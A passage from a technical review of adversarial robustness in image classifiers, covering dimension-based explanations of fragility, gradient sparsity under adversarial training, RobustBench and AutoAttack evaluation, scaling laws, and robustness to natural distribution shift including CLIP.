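Across 18 networks, those with a higher dimension had lower robust accuracy, and random noise was closer to the inputs they classified confidently. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that, in an ordinary network, a class fills so much of image space that every image lies close to it. They argue that robustness requires reducing this dimension.

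The correlation does not establish this causal claim. One problem is that the sampling method ties dimension to fragility, so the dimension and the distance partly measure the same thing. In a fragile network, a short move from the starting noise is enough to reach high confidence, so the samples remain almost pure noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. In a robust network, the search has to change the noise much more, which can leave the samples varying in fewer directions.

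Strictly speaking, the set of confident inputs has the full 3,072 dimensions for all of these networks. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so any input with a probability above 0.9 has a small region around it where the probability stays above 0.9. The networks differ in the shape of this set and in which part of it the search reaches.

Nakkiran's black and white images are a counterexample to the general claim. A linear classifier that compares average brightness with a cut-off is extremely robust on these images. But if the classifier is steep enough, brightening random noise very slightly is enough for it to label the noise white with high confidence. These noise samples would have a participation ratio of about 3,071, so a high dimension is compatible with robustness, at least on simple data.

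Salvatore and colleagues support their argument with a model in which the confident inputs form a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension increases to 3,072, the average squared distance between it and a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas changing every pixel value by $8/255$, the radius in their robustness tests, moves an image by only 1.7. High dimension alone therefore does not make the distances in this model as small as adversarial perturbations.

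Finally, these 18 networks differ in how their developers trained them, and no experiment varied their dimension directly. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without the first causing the second. A better test would train networks to have a low dimension without using adversarial perturbations, then measure their robustness.

Networks trained for the same task vary widely in dimension and robustness, so concentration of measure in the data cannot by itself explain the differences. But the measurements cannot distinguish a geometric cause from non-robust features, because a network that did not rely on such features would also need larger input changes to reach high confidence.

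### Controlling the hidden layers

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, changed the geometry inside the network by training one layer at a time with an added penalty. The penalty pushes the ratio of the distances between classes to the distances within classes towards a target slightly above 1. On handwritten digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, networks with three hidden layers trained this way were about as accurate as ordinarily trained networks, and their accuracy fell more slowly under a one-step gradient attack and random noise.

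This supports the view that the training method affects how fragile a network is on given data, as the theorems on implicit bias predict. The comparison with ordinary training does not isolate the effect of geometry, because it also changes how the layers learn. One-step attacks are also weak evidence, because the networks use tanh units, whose gradients nearly vanish when their inputs are large. This can make an attack fail even though successful perturbations exist nearby.

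### Why adversarial training gives sparse gradients

The input gradient of an ordinary image classifier looks like noise, while that of an adversarially trained one is often concentrated on a few pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain this for two-layer ReLU networks in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$ can raise the output by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients, which have the same role here as the weights of a linear classifier. Adversarial training therefore acts like a penalty on this sum. The penalty favours sparse gradients because, for a gradient of Euclidean length 1, the sum is 1 if the gradient involves a single pixel value and about 55 if it is spread evenly over 3,072 of them.

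Their theorem concerns a close relative of adversarial training that adds this kind of penalty, together with weight decay, to the empirical risk. As the number of examples and the width grow and the radius shrinks at a suitable rate, the best networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible risk. Among all such classifiers, the limit minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1+\alpha\,[f],$$

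where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, $[f]$ is the smallest weight-decay penalty needed to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of the weight-decay strength to $\varepsilon$. In experiments that included CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the average sum of absolute gradients and made the gradients sparser.

The theorem requires $(\log n)^{3/2}/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$ to tend to zero. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and $\varepsilon=8/255$, this quantity is about 5, which is far from the limit the theorem describes. The theorem also describes networks whose training objective is very close to the lowest possible value, and gradient descent may not find such networks.

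This result extends the earlier duality for linear models, in which the norm of the attack determines which weights are most robust. It explains an effect of adversarial training but not why ordinary training produces fragile networks. The theory also makes the testable prediction that training against Euclidean attacks should produce less sparsity, because the penalty for those attacks is the gradient's Euclidean length, which is the same for sparse and spread-out gradients.

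## Measurements of robustness in large trained models

Large image models trained on varied data make fewer errors under natural distribution shift, but without adversarial training, small perturbations chosen to cause errors still succeed almost every time. With adversarial training, larger networks and more data raise robust accuracy, but slowly and with a great deal of computation. These findings come mostly from benchmarks, which measure how often trained networks fail but seldom isolate the cause.

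### How RobustBench measures robust accuracy

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the main test lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. On ImageNet the limit is 4/255. The AutoAttack program runs four attacks. Two follow the gradient and set their step sizes automatically, a third searches for the nearest input that the network classifies differently, and a fourth tries random changes to square patches without using gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

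Testing with only one attack can greatly overstate robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested a face classifier trained with a privacy defence. It classified 95.0% of ordinary images correctly. At a radius of 0.031, its accuracy was 88.8% under the random-squares attack, 16.9% under the nearest-input attack and 0.9% under each of the two gradient attacks. No image was classified correctly under all four attacks, so the robust accuracy was 0%, the same as for an undefended network. Adding an attack can lower the measured robust accuracy but cannot raise it, so every measured value is an upper bound.

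Gradient attacks can fail too, sometimes only because the network's scores are large. With the loss $\log(1+e^{-q})$, where $q$ is the score margin, the slope has size about $e^{-q}$ when $q$ is large. Multiplying the last layer by 100 turns a margin of 10 into 1,000 without making the network more robust, but a computer rounds $e^{-1000}$ to zero, so the computed gradient gives the attack no direction. One of AutoAttack's gradient attacks avoids this by dividing the score margin by a difference between the network's scores, which cancels any rescaling.

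Such problems were common in earlier work. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who developed AutoAttack, retested more than 50 defended networks. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that almost all of them scored lower than their published figures. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that many of those figures had been more than 10 percentage points too high.

AutoAttack can also miss perturbations, so RobustBench invites attacks designed for a particular defence and reports the best known robust accuracy. It also excludes some defences, such as networks with random outputs, which a standard attack can't test reliably. Sampling adds a smaller uncertainty. ImageNet tests normally use 5,000 images, as *EasyRobust* (2025) describes, so a robust accuracy of 62% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

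### The best results and their cost

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 RobustBench entries with ordinary networks. As of July 2026, the newest entry dated from 2024. A higher ImageNet result, which is not among these entries, comes from AdvXL, a method for large-scale adversarial training that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, introduced. The highest AutoAttack results in these two papers are:

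| Data and radius | Network | No perturbation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean radius 0.5 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% |
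| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training by removing small variations of its hidden features around their averages. This can make some gradients zero, so attacks designed for these networks would be a useful test. It is also uncertain which network ranks first, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a different one at the top on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of 73.7%.

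All 186 networks were less accurate on unperturbed images than the best ordinary network for the same data. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Where Bunzel could find the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same design, the robust network was less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. This agrees with the two-feature model of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a robust classifier gives up a useful but fragile feature. The loss of accuracy isn't constant, however. On ImageNet, the average unperturbed accuracy of the robust networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

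### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, continuing long after the network fits its training data usually does little harm. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found in 2020 that in adversarial training, however, robust accuracy on new images peaks and then falls, which they called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, whose robust test accuracy jumped when the step size was first reduced, after 100 epochs, and then dropped as training continued. Rice and colleagues found that stopping at the peak worked about as well as nearly all the newer training methods of the time.

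The effect fits the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. Another possible cause is that the training attack alters some images so that their labels become wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) show an image of a horse that, after the usual ten-step training attack, looks to people like either a dog or a horse but is still labeled "horse". A network that fits many such images is fitting label noise, which by the law of robustness requires a steeper function or more parameters.

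### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues largely avoided repeating images by generating new ones. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. For $N$ parameters and $D$ images of perfect quality, they fitted the test loss as

$$L(N,D)=0.48+\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}.$$

This loss combines performance with and without perturbations. A second fit converts it into robust accuracy, which is about $1.26-0.75L$. Imperfect synthetic images change the constants 0.48 and 9.89, which become 0.56 and 7.5 for the best image generator in the study.

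We can check the law against the largest network in the study, which had 366 million parameters and saw 500 million images. Its two fractions are about 0.06 and 0.08, so the loss is 0.70 and the predicted robust accuracy is about 74%. AutoAttack measured 73.7%. Making both the network and the data ten times larger, which takes a hundred times as much computing, would raise the prediction only to about 78%. With unlimited size, the limit is 84% for images of this quality and 90% for perfect images.

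Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. This estimate relies on a very long extrapolation and assumes that the training method and network design stay the same, so a better method could change it.

For data the size of CIFAR-10, the law of robustness suggested a rough threshold of 150 million parameters, but the fitted curve has no jump there. A network of 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by almost one point with the same amount of computing, because it trained on more images. This result suggests that a lack of parameters was not the main obstacle for the larger network, but it doesn't refute the law, which concerns networks that fit the noise in their labels.

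The data theorem correctly predicts that more data improves robustness, since the gains over the 47% robust accuracy that Schmidt and colleagues measured in 2018 relied heavily on extra data. But it doesn't predict how slow the improvement is. In the theorem's Gaussian model, 25 examples were enough for robustness, while under the fitted law, ten times as many images would add only about 2 points to the largest network's robust accuracy.

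### When the right answer changes

The test itself may account for part of the predicted ceiling. After attacking their best network, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team to classify the 2,629 test images that it got wrong. On average, the team members did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy is 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks.

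With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the study found 727 images that no longer clearly showed the labelled class. For 39% of these, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. An adversarial perturbation is supposed to leave the right answer unchanged, so a radius of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and human accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5%.

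The human figure does not measure robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network and nobody searched for the perturbation that would most confuse each person. It also comes from a very small sample of three colleagues. The two 90% figures could agree by coincidence, since one is an extrapolation to perfect data and unlimited size and the other depends on which network the attack targeted. The gap that remains on valid images, 79.5% against 96.5%, is a more secure finding because flawed test images cannot explain it.

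### Larger networks and more data on ImageNet

AdvXL makes large-scale adversarial training affordable by doing most of it on small images with weak attacks, followed by a short stage with full-size images and stronger attacks. Wang and colleagues varied network size, data and training length. This table gives the results under a 20-step gradient attack, with ViT-B the smallest network and ViT-H the largest:

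| Network | Data added to ImageNet's 1.3 million images | Images seen in the first stage | No perturbation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L | 13 million labelled images | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | 13 million labelled images | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
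| ViT-H | 13 million labelled images | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion web images | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On the original data, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H did not improve robustness. With more data and longer training, the larger network was 2.2 points better. New images also helped ViT-L when the total number of images seen stayed the same, so more varied data has some benefit even without longer training. Several things change at once in the last row, so the table cannot show how much each contributed.

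Bubeck and Sellke had guessed that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The best AdvXL network has one billion and reaches 71.0% robust accuracy. The best earlier network in Wang and colleagues' comparison had about 200 million and reached 59.6%. The larger network is more robust, as Bubeck and Sellke expected, but it was also trained on a thousand times as much data, so this comparison doesn't test their estimate.

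The AdvXL network was also robust to kinds of perturbation that its training did not include. The training perturbations were limited only in how much they changed each pixel value, but the network's robust accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 2 was 70.4%, up from 56.2% for the best earlier network. In linear models, the most robust weights depend on the norm of the attack, but these results show that a large network can become more robust in several norms at once.

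### Natural shifts and the accuracy line

Even a careful copy of a test set can introduce a distribution shift. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and others built a new ImageNet test set by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. Networks with higher accuracy on the old set generally had higher accuracy on the new one too, and the gains were larger on the new set than on the old. This is evidence against the explanation that years of tuning had fitted the networks to the old test set.

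John Miller and others found in 2021 that this regularity holds for many networks and many natural shifts. Let $A_P$ be the accuracy on the original distribution and $A_Q$ the accuracy after the shift. With $\Phi$ defined for Gaussian variables as before, the networks lie close to a line

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_Q)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_P)+b.$$

For example, if $a=1$ and $b=-0.4$, a network with 76% accuracy before the shift has 62% after it, and one with 90% before has 81% after. A 14-point gain on the original data becomes a 19-point gain on the new data.

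Such a line can arise in a simple model. Suppose two classes have centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $w$ of length 1 then has accuracy $\Phi(w\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. If the new source multiplies the centres by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, the accuracy becomes $\Phi(\alpha\,w\cdot\mu/(\gamma\sigma))$. Every classifier therefore lies on the same line, with slope $\alpha/\gamma$ and $b=0$.

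Accuracies on the old and new data stop following the line if the new data adds noise in only some directions, because two classifiers with equal accuracy on the old data may depend on those directions to different degrees. Miller and others found weaker relations for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for tissue images from new hospitals. The tumour detectors of Aguilar and colleagues departed from the line in a similar way. Adversarial perturbations are a more extreme exception. Ordinarily trained networks with higher accuracy on clean images still have almost no robust accuracy at the standard radii.

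### CLIP and varied training data

CLIP, which Alec Radford and others at OpenAI introduced in 2021, is much more accurate on other test sets of the ImageNet classes than ordinary classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy. It learned from 400 million images with captions, and it classifies a photograph by choosing the class description that best matches it. The largest version and a standard ResNet-101 both had an accuracy of 76.2% on ImageNet. On the new ImageNet test set, CLIP scored 70.1% and the ResNet-101 scored 64.3%. On sketches of the same classes, the scores were 60.2% for CLIP and 25.2% for the ResNet-101.

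CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in its data, its use of language and its loss function, so this comparison does not identify the cause of its robustness. Alex Fang and others separated these factors in 2022 by training models that differed in only some of them. They concluded that the variety of the training data was the main cause and that the other factors contributed little or nothing. Web images include drawings, photos with unusual backgrounds and photos from many kinds of camera, so a sketch is much closer to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet.

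More recent measurements suggest that the choice of data matters as well as the amount. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision and vision-language models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used visible changes rather than the small worst-case perturbations that the title suggests. These included altered colours, overlaid patterns, pasted objects, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings. For each change, they measured how many of the images a model had originally classified correctly were misclassified after the change.

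Across the models, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. Larger models usually have more training data, so these effects overlap. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect fell to 0.5 points for data and 12.5 points for size. The fit used only the number of images, not their quality or variety, so it does not show that data is unimportant. The best model, the largest DINOv2, was trained on 142 million selected images and had a failure rate of 10.3%, about half the rate expected from the size trend. Two SigLIP models nearly matched it after training on about 155 times as many images.

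The benefit of model size may also depend on the training data. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that in most tests, enlarging vision transformers improved robustness no more than enlarging ResNets did when the models were trained on the medium-sized ImageNet-21k dataset.

People were still more accurate than the models on an easy ten-class task with colourful patterns laid over the images. Six participants stayed above 93% accuracy at every pattern strength, while the best models reached only about 87% under the strongest pattern. Training a ResNet50 on such patterns helped it with patterns that had new shapes, but not with patterns that had new colours. This agrees with the theory of distribution shift, in which examples from one new source give no guarantee for another.

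### Why the two failures respond differently

CLIP's varied training data does not protect it similarly against adversarially chosen perturbations. Christian Schlarmann and others reported in 2024 that changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 reduces its ImageNet accuracy to about zero. AdvXL also learned from captioned web images, but with adversarial training, and it kept 71.0% accuracy under changes of up to 4/255. Scale and varied data therefore improve robustness to natural shift on their own, but large gains in adversarial robustness have so far also required adversarial training.

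The two gains are hard to compare directly because an attacker adapts to each network, while a benchmark of natural shifts does not. Halving the number of harmful perturbations around every photograph could leave robust accuracy unchanged, because an attacker needs only one.

The theory of features predicts a difference of this kind. Collecting photographs from more sources supplies counterexamples, such as cows on sand, to spurious features, but not to non-robust features, because ordinary photographs rarely contain the precise pattern that an attacker would add. More ordinary data can even help a network learn the non-robust features better. Feature averaging leads to the same expectation, since a network trained on clustered data stays fragile however many examples it sees.

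In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, enough ordinary examples produce robustness without adversarial training. But CLIP is still fragile after training on 400 million images, which is evidence that a shortage of data is not the whole explanation for photographs. High-dimensional geometry could also explain some of CLIP's fragility, because even very rare errors can lie close to most inputs. However, adversarially trained models are far more robust despite lower accuracy on ordinary images, so geometry alone cannot explain why CLIP is so fragile.

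A robust accuracy of zero on a benchmark could come from non-robust features, feature averaging, superposition or sensitivity left over from the initial weights, and the score does not distinguish between them. More detailed measurements of an attack do not necessarily help. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, and found that adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similarly stable gradient directions.

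Leaderboard entries are also hard to compare because they differ in size, data, design and training method all at once. Experiments that change one factor, like those of Fang and others on CLIP and some of the AdvXL comparisons, can show that varied data or longer training helps. To find out which features a network gains or loses as a result, researchers need a further intervention, such as the relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues, whose experiments used networks far smaller than CLIP.
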